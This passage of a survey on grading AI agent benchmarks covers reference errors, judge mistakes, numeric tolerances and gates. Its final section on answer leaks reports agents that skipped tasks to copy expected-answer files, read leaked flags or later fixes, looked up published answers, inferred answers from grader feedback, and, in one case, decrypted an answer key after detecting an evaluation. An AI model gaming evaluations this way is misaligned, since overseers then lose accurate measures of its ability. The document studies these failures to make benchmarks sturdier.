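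Material from the wrong source does harm too. Giving the judge passages from a different RAGTruth question raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the right passages. In another experiment, a model revised its responses according to the judge's complaints. When the judge had not seen the instruction, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any complaints raised the share to 87%. The complaints caused the model to break requirements it had already met, much as the false label caused Wahi's optimizer to delete correct rules.

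The evidence about references comes from only one judge, one summarisation dataset and one question-answering dataset. Each experiment gave similar results in three runs, so chance variation in the judge's verdicts is unlikely to explain them, but they may not extend to other judges or tasks. The question-answering experiment was also exploratory.

Hosho's researchers recorded 83 testable claims before running the relevant experiments, and tested 81 of them. Of these, 32 met the thresholds set in advance, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The failures included most attempts to use information theory to predict how much a source would help on a particular item. The researchers also predicted that a judge without the source would do worse when it couldn't see the question, but its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145.

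Both predictions about reference summaries met their thresholds. But the researchers had already seen some of the FRANK results when they wrote the predictions. They also kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

### References that are too brief

The study of Korean fire-safety law in *Beyond Case Law* shows how a short reference can lead to false fails. Of the judge's verdicts, 10.8% were false fails and 0.9% were false passes. The references were replies from the National Fire Agency to questions from the public, and some were very short. The judge had to decide whether an answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer" and return only a 1 or a 0. Its prompt gave no instructions on how to treat correct information that the official reply left out.

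One person asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might qualify under an exemption for places open to outside air, and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including that one. The judge failed the answer, but the human raters passed it. There is some case for the judge's verdict, because several of the other exemptions, such as the one for bathrooms, have little to do with ramps. But the raters could check the list against the legal documents, whereas the judge had only the short official reply.

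The rarer false passes tended to be answers that were too general. When someone asked about the inspection deadline for a military building with no recorded approval date, the agency directed them to the Ministry of National Defense. GPT-4o recommended asking the fire authorities, and the judge accepted that answer.

The researchers suggest trying different prompts or several judges. Several judges with the same short reference would probably make many of the same mistakes, so giving the judge the legal documents as well seems more promising. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* suggests that the judge might still rely mainly on the short reference, so the prompt would need to state that the documents can support details the reference omits.

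### Should the judge follow a reference it thinks is wrong?

A judge that follows every reference will repeat errors like the one in Wahi's tax example, but if it corrects references, it will sometimes replace a right answer with its own wrong one. In the swapped-reference experiments, some judges overrode references even when told not to.

Hosho's failed prediction about hiding the question may be another example. Without the supporting facts, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers when its prompt included the question and 20% when it didn't. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* suggests that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and grade against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

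Whether a judge should follow the reference or its own answer when the two disagree depends on which is more reliable. In the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, the best model answered 48.2% of the corrected questions correctly. Even if 29% of the references were wrong, 71% would be right, so a judge of the same ability that substituted its own answer whenever it disagreed would introduce more errors than it corrected. A much stronger judge could be more reliable than the references, but for data planted in an application, even a strong judge usually sees only part of the records.

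For tasks with exact answers, the judge should therefore grade against the reference and leave corrections to a separate step. In a second call after the verdict, a model could assess whether the reference looks wrong and why. Separating the calls avoids prompting the judge to doubt the reference while grading. It also keeps grading consistent, because a person can correct the reference once and regrade every agent, whereas a judge might override it for one agent and follow it for the next.

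### Accepting more than one answer

The simplest way to fix a narrow reference is to use a list of acceptable answers, as the web benchmark TimeWarp does. This works well when the alternatives are few and known, such as two possible meeting times. Each added answer needs checking, because an agent that gives a wrong answer will pass if that answer is on the list.

When there are too many valid answers to list, the grader can check the conditions an answer must meet. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. Shi and colleagues criticise the task's grader for giving no credit when the agent succeeds by a slightly different route. A check that everyone is free at the chosen time and has an invitation would accept any valid route. It would also need to cover every requirement in the instruction, or a meeting of the wrong length could pass.

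Shi and colleagues fixed one of their own tasks in this way. The agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, and most of the score originally came from matching expected files. They now recalculate the results from the agent's submitted work and use the expected files only as a secondary check. This approach suits work that a program can check by calculation. For summaries, the evidence from FRANK favours giving the judge the source without the reference summary.

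### Finding the faulty references

People can't recheck every reference in a large benchmark, but they can start with the tasks that strong agents always fail. In one of Wahi's cases, the reference required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so consistent failure on that task suggests that the reference is wrong.

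Humanity's Last Exam filtered for questions that models failed, which raised the share of questions with wrong references. The same effect makes it efficient to audit a benchmark by reviewing a strong agent's failures. In a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 50 false references, an agent that can solve 80% of the sound tasks will fail 190 of the 950 sound tasks and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. A reviewer who checks these failures will find a false reference in about one of every five. If the agent can solve only 20% of the sound tasks, the reviewer would have to check about 810 failures, and only about 6% would have false references.

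Models' confidence can further narrow the search for wrong references. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, models had often been confident in answers that were marked wrong under the original references. On the questions that the audit changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and correctness, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. If several different models confidently give the same answer and it contradicts the reference, that answer is therefore worth checking early, although the models may have learned the same mistake.

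*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a benchmark written by workshop contributors, used several of these methods. Five models attempted each question without seeing the answer, and the organisers accepted the question if at most three solved it. After reading the models' replies, many contributors revised their questions and some revised their answers. Contributors then reviewed one another's questions, and a language model checked them for errors. Writing out full solutions also revealed mistakes in several cases. Finally, contributors rechecked any of their own questions that no model had solved. This recheck is well targeted, but a contributor who made a mistake once may make it again.

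*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict a character's decisions, brought in four experts who had not worked on the benchmark. Three answered 176 multiple-choice questions without seeing the reference answers. All three chose the reference answer on 157 questions, and two chose it on the other 19. The fourth expert reviewed those 19 and upheld every reference answer. Hiding the answers prevented the first three from simply agreeing with them, but the fourth could see them. Although the experts found no faults in the 176 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. Agreement is also weaker evidence here than in mathematics, because the right answer is a judgement about what a character would do.

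Human review doesn't settle every dispute, as the 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam show. Developers can report results with and without the tasks whose references are disputed, so readers can see how much those references affect the results.

Checking only failures also biases the results, because corrections can only raise the agent's score. It misses false passes, where the agent made the same mistake as the reference. An audit should therefore include a random sample of passed tasks, and reviewers should work out the answers before seeing the references.

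## Who should do the arithmetic?

A grader with a correct reference may still have to do arithmetic. The reference may contain only the inputs to a sum, the agent may have answered in another unit, or the two numbers may differ slightly, in which case the grader must decide whether the difference matters. A model judge that does this work inside its reply can make mistakes that are hard to spot. Code does the same work reliably, but it first has to find the right number in the agent's output.

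### What the reference leaves to the judge

For the clinical-trial report in Gym-Anything, Aggarwal and colleagues give the judge the finished count of active participants, 14 − 3 − 2 = 9, so the judge only has to find the number in the report and compare it with 9.

Suppose the note had listed only the counts: 18 people screened, 14 randomised, 3 completed and 2 discontinued. Any current model can do the subtraction, but choosing which numbers to use is harder, because people who were only screened never joined the trial and people who completed it are no longer active. Starting from 18 instead of 14 gives 13, and failing to subtract the dropouts gives 11. A judge that makes the same mistake as the agent will pass a wrong report.

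Some prompts leave far more to the judge. The finance prompt in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) has one model find the number in the answer, convert units such as millions and billions of dollars, apply a tolerance and return a score. If the question asks for a particular unit, the judge must normally reject an equivalent amount in another unit. The prompt also requires the judge to return the number and its unit as separate fields, so a few lines of code could do the remaining steps.

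*StudyBench* (2026) tests models on physics and astronomy problems, and its judge must allow for "reasonable rounding" without being given a limit. If the reference is 9.81, most judges would presumably pass 9.8, but it is much less clear whether they would pass 10.

### A rule for near misses

A tolerance rule makes that decision in advance. A common form is

|x − x*| ≤ max(a, r·|x*|)

where x is the agent's answer, x* is the expected value, a is an absolute margin and r is a relative one. The larger margin applies. The table uses a = 0.01 and r = 2%.

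| Expected value | Relative margin | Margin that applies | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 48,000 | 960 | 960 | 47,040 to 48,960 |
| 4%, stored as 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.92% to 4.08% |
| 4%, stored as 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 3% to 5% |

For the small value, the absolute margin prevents the rule from failing an answer over a tiny rounding difference. For the large value, the relative margin sets the limit. For the percentage, the rule can go wrong because the absolute margin's unit silently changes with how the program stores percentages. An answer of 3.5% fails if it is stored as 3.5 but passes if it is stored as 0.035. A relative margin of 2% is also easy to confuse with a margin of two percentage points, which would accept anything from 2% to 6%.

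Temperature causes a similar problem for the relative margin. Five per cent of 27°C is 1.35 degrees, but five per cent of the same temperature in kelvins, 300.15, is about 15 degrees.

Counts usually need no tolerance. A 5% margin on the clinical report's count of 9 is 0.45, so only 9 would pass, but the same margin on a count of 40 would accept 38. The SkyHigh range of 133 to 137 minutes comes from setting a = 2 and r = 0 in the rule.

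Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, do all the grading arithmetic in code. Their benchmark has 436 atmospheric science problems. The model being tested writes a program, and the grader runs it and compares its output with the reference answer. The grader converts units with a fixed table and accepts a relative error of up to 5%. A relative margin doesn't work when the expected value is zero, so in that case the grader uses an absolute one. A problem can have several accepted values, for example when textbooks disagree about the sign of a quantity. The model must get every quantity in the problem right.

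They also measured the effect of the tolerance on 670 problems from an earlier benchmark. Raising it from 5% to 20% increased the scores of six models by only 1.9 to 3.4 points and left their order unchanged. Faulty answer keys mattered more, since dropping the problems that an audit had flagged raised scores by 6 to 18 points. The small effect of the tolerance suggests that most wrong answers to these problems are not near misses, as one would expect in physics, where using the wrong method tends to give a very different number. This is less likely to hold for counts and bookkeeping totals, where a single missed record may change the answer by 1%.

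A tolerance should therefore be narrower than the gap between the right answer and the likely wrong ones. Ran and colleagues applied this rule to 67 trap problems, each altered so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. They kept a trap only if the wrong answer was far outside the tolerance, and the smallest gap was 13%. For tasks with distractors, the builder can likewise calculate the total an agent would get by including each distractor and confirm that the grader rejects it.

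The grader must also handle scores exactly at the threshold correctly. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which agents were told to optimise to a stated score. The graders required a score above that threshold, so they failed models that followed the instruction and stopped at exactly the stated score. Writing "<" instead of "≤" is enough to cause this error.

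### The radius of WASP-12b

The star-dimming task in Gym-Anything has no stated tolerance, and its expected value doesn't match its own formula. After measuring the dip in the star's light, the agent has to estimate the radius of the planet, WASP-12b. The planet blocks a share of the light roughly equal to its area divided by the star's, so if δ is the depth of the dip,

planet's radius = √δ × star's radius

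The judge's note gives a depth of 1.4%, and the instruction gives a stellar radius of 1.599 times the Sun's. Multiplying the stellar radius by the square root of the depth, 0.1183, gives a planet radius of 0.1892 solar radii. The Sun's radius is about 9.73 times Jupiter's, so the answer is 1.84 Jupiter radii. (This uses Jupiter's equatorial radius. Its average radius is slightly smaller and gives 1.88.) The note gives about 1.79 and cites the same formula.

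Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because any depth that rounds to 1.4% gives a radius between 1.81 and 1.87. To get 1.79, the depth would have to be about 1.32% or the star about 1.55 times the size of the Sun. The 1.79 figure may come from a published measurement that used slightly different inputs.

A judge could trust the 1.79 or compute 1.84 from the formula. The table shows how the judge would grade the same answers under each approach.

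| Agent's answer | Tolerance | Judge trusts 1.79 | Judge recalculates 1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 | 2% | Pass | Fail |
| 1.84 | 2% | Fail | Pass |
| 1.90 | 2% | Fail | Fail |
| 1.76 | 5% | Pass | Pass |
| 1.84 | 5% | Pass | Pass |
| 1.90 | 5% | Fail | Pass |

With a 2% tolerance, the judge that relies on the note fails an agent that did the calculation correctly. A 10% tolerance would pass all three answers under either approach, but the task doesn't specify a tolerance. The problem may go unnoticed because the checklist item requires only that the agent "calculates and reports" the radius. A judge could therefore pass any plausible number, and the expected value would have little effect on the grade.

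A single expected radius is a poor test here even if it is right. The images are real and noisy, so a careful agent might measure a depth of 1.5% and correctly calculate a radius of 1.91, which is more than 6% above the note's value. Checking the measurement and the calculation separately would be better. The grader could compare the agent's depth with an accepted range, then use code to check that the reported radius follows from that depth. An agent that reported 1.5% and 1.91 would pass both checks, but one that reported 1.5% and 1.79, perhaps because it had copied a published value, would fail the second.

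The mismatch in the note is also easy to catch when the task is built. Somebody only has to run the formula once and compare the result with the value beside it.

### An unfinished sum

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that passed a wrong answer even though it had the right total. A task in WebArena, the browser benchmark, asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge accepted this.

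The judge only had to add two numbers and compare the result with 63. The agent never stated a total, so no number in its reply directly conflicted with the reference. The judge may have seen two plausible times and not added them. The example doesn't show how often this happens. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, but that estimate also covers other faults, such as a judge that accepted empty replies on tasks with no answer.

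The paper's main product is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for people who build agent benchmarks. It covers whether only an agent with the relevant skill can solve a task, whether the grader passes only successful attempts, and whether the published report discloses known faults. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

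Two of the requirements would help with the airport question. The first is that the instruction must specify the answer format the grader expects. If WebArena had asked for the total in minutes as a single whole number, the agent would have had to finish the sum, and code could have rejected 53. The second is evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. The paper's main text faults WebArena for not validating its judge, but the detailed assessment in the appendix awards the point because WebArena's developers had measured the judge's accuracy. Meeting this requirement may not be enough, because a judge can be accurate overall and still do poorly on the few answers that require a sum.

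### Correct rounding marked as wrong

Code can misgrade numbers just as badly if someone sets the wrong tolerance. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that the benchmark's grader penalised an answer of 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after several fixes.

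Most of that increase came from replacing the scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools. The new scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and corrected grading raised it to 95%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers. They marked eight tasks as correct after checking them by hand and removed a ninth because its data had disappeared from the web. Some of the eight involved ambiguous instructions, so rounding explains only part of the gain from grading.

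The tolerance had come from a sensible idea. The developers ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. The standard formula for three runs is

mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the runs give 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, s is 0.1 and the interval runs from about 95.6 to 96.6. But if the code gives exactly the same result every time, s is zero and so is the width of the interval. The grader then rejects any difference at all, which makes it strictest about the papers that are easiest to reproduce.

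Setting an absolute margin of a = 0.005 in the tolerance rule would have fixed this, because rounding to two decimal places changes a number by at most 0.005. The answer 96.12 is 0.004991 below the expected value, so it would pass.

Nobody noticed at first because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark came out. An agent that can't get a paper's code to run never gets an answer close enough for the fifth digit to matter. The developers found faults like these only once an agent was solving most of the tasks, so a tolerance that has caused no complaints may just not have been applied to many correct answers.

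### When code can't find the number

Code fails more often at finding numbers than at comparing them. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of Korean mathematics exam questions, GPT-5 judged every answer with the correct one in its prompt, and a rule-based program also graded the questions whose answers are whole numbers. The program could extract a final answer from only 70,431 of the 95,072 runs on those questions (74.1%), but where it could, it agreed with the judge 99.31% of the time.

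So a strong judge makes few mistakes when it only has to compare two whole numbers. But in 351 of its 483 disagreements with the program, the judge passed an answer that the program failed, and in the other 132 it did the reverse. The paper reports no systematic tendency, but the ratio is nearly three to one in favour of leniency. Some of the errors may be the program's. The judge's accuracy is unknown on the other quarter of the runs, which the program couldn't read and where a judge is most useful.

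*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) compares two ways of grading the same answers, a string-matching program and a model judge. The answers came from twelve models responding to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The string-matching program could fail "19,000 crore" because the reference read "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million). The two methods' rankings of the models had a correlation of −0.27, which is not statistically different from zero.

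A check with human answers suggests that formatting causes a large part of the problem. A second person answered 44 of the numerical questions without seeing the references, and the program counted eight answers as disagreements. Pall reviewed all eight and found that the two people had reached equivalent results every time, but had written out different amounts of working or used different symbols and units.

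More elaborate code can handle some of this. The scorer in *EvoSkill* (2026), a system that develops new skills for agents, looks for words such as "million" near each number and converts the number before comparing it. It usually ignores numbers between 1900 and 2100, so that "reported in 2023" doesn't count as an answer. Each rule fixes one problem but may create another, for example when an amount is 2,050.

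A different risk is that a grader searching loosely for the right number will pass an agent that didn't give that number as its answer. Zhu and colleagues found that a few tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, would pass an agent that printed the entire database, because the expected text would be somewhere in it. Shi and colleagues warn about the same fault in graders for office work, where an agent can get full marks for an unlabeled list of numbers. The grader has to identify which number the agent gives as its answer.

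One common compromise is to check answers with code first and send only the failures to a model judge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades search questions this way. An answer that exactly matches the reference passes, and the judge reviews the rest. This saves money and accepts correct answers that differ from the reference only in wording. But because the judge never reviews answers that have already passed, it can raise the exact-match score but never lower it.

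Pall tried a similar combination, and it changed the ranking considerably. Accuracy ranged from 75.1% to 89.7% with string matching alone, and from 94.1% to 98.0% when either grader could pass an answer. The model that had ranked last moved into a tie for first. Pall doesn't treat any of the three rankings as the true one. The combination also wouldn't prevent the airport mistake, because the judge would pass the answer even though the code failed to find "63".

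### Scale's tests

Scale AI has published evidence against both kinds of grader. Its judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A pass mark of 50% would have hidden the difference, because all three copies would have failed. The difference would matter in reinforcement learning, where the training program would treat one copy as better than another. One output isn't enough to show how much the judge's scores usually vary.

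Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 programmatic checks for office tasks, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in each of 38 deliverables, such as spreadsheets and memos. All 38 altered deliverables still passed their checks, 25 of them with full marks. The checks detected the error in the other 13 but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item among many in a weighted average.

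Scale sells training data and evaluations, and the article recommends the combination of code and judges that Scale uses, which is a reason for caution about the recommendation. It is less of a reason to doubt the corruption test, which exposed faults in Scale's own checks. The sample of 38 is small but large enough to show that the problem is common. If these tasks are typical, probably between 50% and 79% of such checks miss the error completely. Shi and colleagues don't report how their judge scored the altered files, so the test doesn't show that a judge would have done better.

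Gym-Anything's model-written scripts, which agreed with people on only 43.3% of runs, failed for a different reason. They mostly had trouble reading the agent's files to find the answer. Scale's checks could read the files, since they gave the reference answers full marks, but they either didn't test the number that mattered or gave it too little weight. Neither result is evidence that code is bad at comparing two numbers.

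Running a check on the reference answer catches many reading failures, but it won't reveal if the check ignores the key number, because the correct file will still get full marks. Changing the number and running the check again will reveal this, and it takes very little work.

### Hard gates

A hard gate prevents a wrong key number from disappearing into an average. If any gated value is wrong, the whole score becomes zero:

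S = G × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ and sᵢ are the weight and score of each item, and G is 1 if every gated value is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a financial memo has 20 equally weighted items and only the headline profit is wrong. The memo scores 95% without a gate and zero if the profit is gated.

Gym-Anything's pass rate already counts a task only if the agent gets every item right, but its average score gives partial credit, so the agent that saved 125 minutes instead of 135 still got 70 points.

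*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) uses gates to grade reports by research agents. In one of its 70 tasks, a single wrong revenue figure would lead a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion on a faulty basis. Experts score each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including the accuracy of its data, and a zero on any criterion sets the combined score to zero. To count as acceptable, a report also needs an average score of at least 2.5 and must pass at least 80% of the yes-or-no checks for its task.

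These gates separate usable reports from those that only look good. The three agents had average combined scores of 61.4, 52.6 and 38.5 out of 100, but only 13% to 16% of their reports were acceptable. However, the gates apply to broad criteria, not to specific numbers. A task has about 15 yes-or-no checks, so a report that fails only the check on its key figure would still pass about 93% of them. Whether it is rejected depends on how severely the expert marks the error.

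Gates also magnify the grader's mistakes. If a gated check wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, a perfect run scores zero 5% of the time. With five such checks that make independent errors, it scores zero 23% of the time. A gate is therefore suitable only for a value that somebody has verified and that code can compare. The SkyHigh total meets these conditions, but the radius of WASP-12b doesn't, because a gate at 1.79 with a narrow tolerance would give zero to every agent that followed the formula correctly.

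A single pass-or-fail result is also a poor guide for training, since an agent that does nearly everything right gets the same zero as one that does nothing. Shi and colleagues criticize OSWorld 2.0 for this, yet also recommend hard gates. The two positions are compatible if the developer uses the gate to decide whether the work is acceptable and trains on the item scores, which measure how close the agent came.

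### Dividing the work

For tasks with an exact answer, the evidence favours using code for every calculation and a model for reading what the agent produced. Applied to the SkyHigh task, the division would look like this:

| Step | Who does it | In the SkyHigh task |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the expected value | Code, when the task is built | Add 45 and 90 to get 135 |
| Find the agent's answer | Code if the format is fixed, otherwise a model | Read "2 h 15 min" as 2 hours and 15 minutes |
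| Convert units | Code | 135 minutes |
| Compare | Code | Accept 133 to 137 |
| Apply the gate | Code | Fail the run if the total is outside the range |
| Assess the agent's steps | Model judge | Check that the agent found the October flights |

The model that finds the answer should copy the original text as well as the number, so a person can check the number. It should also be able to reply that there is no clear answer, in line with Anthropic's advice to let judges return "Unknown". For the airport question, it would report two times and no total, and the code would fail the answer or send it to a person, depending on the benchmark's rules.

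This model doesn't need the expected value, and knowing it could bias the model's reading. If a screenshot is blurred, a model that knows the answer is 135 may be more likely to read 185 as 135. The expected value can go directly to the code instead.

Reading can still go wrong, and images are the hardest case. When Scale's judge graded the financial memo with its charts missing, it marked the chart items as correct even though it noted that it couldn't verify the data. With the charts included, it caught a bar that showed a loss as a gain. A program that reads only text could not have found that error, so a model is worth using here as long as it gets the whole file.

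None of these studies tests the complete arrangement against a single judge on the same agent runs. A developer can at least test each grader beforehand on answers whose grades are already known. For SkyHigh, the grader should pass 135, 137 and "2 h 15 min". It should fail 138, 90 (which leaves out a flight), "45 minutes and 90 minutes" (which leaves the sum unfinished) and an empty file.

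## How can an agent obtain the expected answer without doing the task?

A grader that has the right total and compares numbers correctly will still pass an agent that copied the total. If the judge's note for the SkyHigh task were in a folder the agent could open, the agent could save 135 without looking at any flights. The corrupted-number tests described earlier can't reveal this copying, because they check whether a grader detects a wrong value, and the copied value is correct.

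An answer leak is any route by which the grader's information reaches the agent. Evaluators have found answers in files in the agent's environment and on public web pages. An agent may also have learned the answer in training, or may infer it from the grader's feedback.

### Files within the agent's reach

Shi and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers and copied the text word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed. Scale uses the trajectory to flag such a run as cheating by the agent. Shi and colleagues don't explain how the agent had access to the file or how often agents opened it.

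Scale treats a rubric that is easy to game as a separate problem. In its task with a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, one matching number earned credit three times, once in each file. An agent can benefit from that without reading anything it shouldn't. Scale merged the repeated rubric items when it began to recalculate results from the submitted work.

In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, an agent proves it succeeded by submitting a secret string called a flag. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used Cybench in its own tests, it discovered that one task's configuration file accidentally contained the flag and that agents had found it.

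A software repository's history can contain the answer to a task. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified are real ones that the projects have since fixed, so a repository's record of later changes may include the fix. After other users of the benchmark reported this problem, CAISI searched its logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

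The people who submit an agent can also supply it with the answers. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, copies its test files into the environment only after the agent has finished, according to its *Task overview*. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes two cases that this did not prevent. One company's agent carried encrypted solutions in its program, and the company later apologised. Another company uploaded each task's test files while setting up its agent, which it called an accident. The Terminal-Bench team removed both entries. It now requires a trajectory for every passing run and has a model judge review each one.

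### Answers published online

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents come across a benchmark's answers. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three question-answering benchmarks and logged every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

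| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. The contaminated questions could have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the published one and chose the published one.

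A loss of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall benchmark score by only about half a point. That wouldn't reverse even o3's 2.2-point lead over o4-mini, which Han and colleagues cite to argue that 3% can be decisive. The true effect may be larger, since their detector recognised copies on only one site, and only if the address contained the benchmark's name. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages from before the benchmark's release, so newer pages evidently helped, although not all of them would have been leaks.

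*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaked answers on any website. The main tests ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on medical questions. A model judge then checked whether the pages the agent had visited gave the answer. The shares below come from the paper's counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Share |
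|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

MedMCQA consists of old exam questions that many revision sites reproduce. Web search raised the agent's score on it from 72.5% to 87.3%. When the agent found the answer online, it was right about 97.5% of the time. If it would otherwise have got 72.5% of those questions right, leaked answers account for about 6 of the 15 points it gained from searching.

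The paper's headline estimate, that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It appears to come from comparing the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) with its accuracy on the 77 where no search result pointed to a benchmark or exam site (20.8%). Most of the other 72 questions involved only a suspicious web address, not a leaked answer, and the three leaked answers can explain at most 2 percentage points. With so few questions, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

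Leak rates also vary greatly between agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while the rate for Tongyi was 2.7%. In the earlier study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a simple search returned the correct answer and a good part of the question for 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

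Agents have used the web in the same way on other tasks. CAISI found that GPT-5 used online write-ups to solve Cybench challenges three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it had to fix. Terminal-Bench gave a score of zero to several runs in which one company's agent had downloaded the solution and added it to its working instructions.

### The BrowseComp answer key

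BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and its published answers are encrypted. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key.

Anthropic later improved its method of detecting such cases and corrected the scores in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 come from their respective system cards.

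| Model and set-up | Unintended solutions flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and re-ran; 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and re-ran; 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

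In the re-runs, the models answered 13 of the 22 questions correctly without the leak. An agent that takes a shortcut may still be able to do the task, so marking every shortcut answer wrong probably makes the single-agent scores slightly too low. Re-running takes more work but gives a fairer estimate. All four corrections are smaller than one point, so the case matters more as a sign that encrypting an answer key no longer reliably protects it than for its effect on these scores.

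### Answers learned in training

An agent may know the answer before the run begins because the benchmark was in its training data. *JudgeAgent* (2025) demonstrates this effect with several models trained on a benchmark's own questions. They improved markedly on those questions but much less on further questions built from them.

Invented data protect a task only until somebody publishes them. No model could have learned the SkyHigh total before Gym-Anything came out, but Aggarwal and colleagues give the total, 135, in their paper and have released the task files. A model trained on either could answer without opening Aerobridge. The star-dimming task had this problem from the start because astronomers had already published the planet's radius.

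Gym-Anything also includes tasks for training, and a model could learn from a training task that closely resembles a test task. Aggarwal and colleagues have a language model rate the similarity of each pair of tasks for the same program from 1 to 8. They link any pair rated 4 or higher, then put each group of linked tasks entirely in either the training set or the test set. A manual check showed that this links some tasks unnecessarily but misses very few real overlaps.

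Even an agent that runs many web searches may be answering from memory. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study by Fan and colleagues in which more than half of the agents' search queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from earlier results. When relevant evidence turned up, the agents used it less than a third of the time. A judge that sees the right answer after ten searches could easily assume the agent found it by searching.

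### Feedback that reveals the value

An agent that can submit an answer, learn the result and try again can gradually work out the expected answer from the grader's replies. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests whether agents can develop other agents, uses a model to audit each run for repeated submissions to the same problem with changing answers. Some of its problems come from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Learning only that a guess is wrong rules out one number, but learning that it is too high or too low can rule out half of the remaining numbers, so ten such replies are enough to identify the answer.

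A tolerance makes guessing easier. The SkyHigh range accepts five whole numbers, so a blind guess is five times as likely to pass as it would be if only 135 counted. Long secret strings are much harder to guess. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none succeeded.

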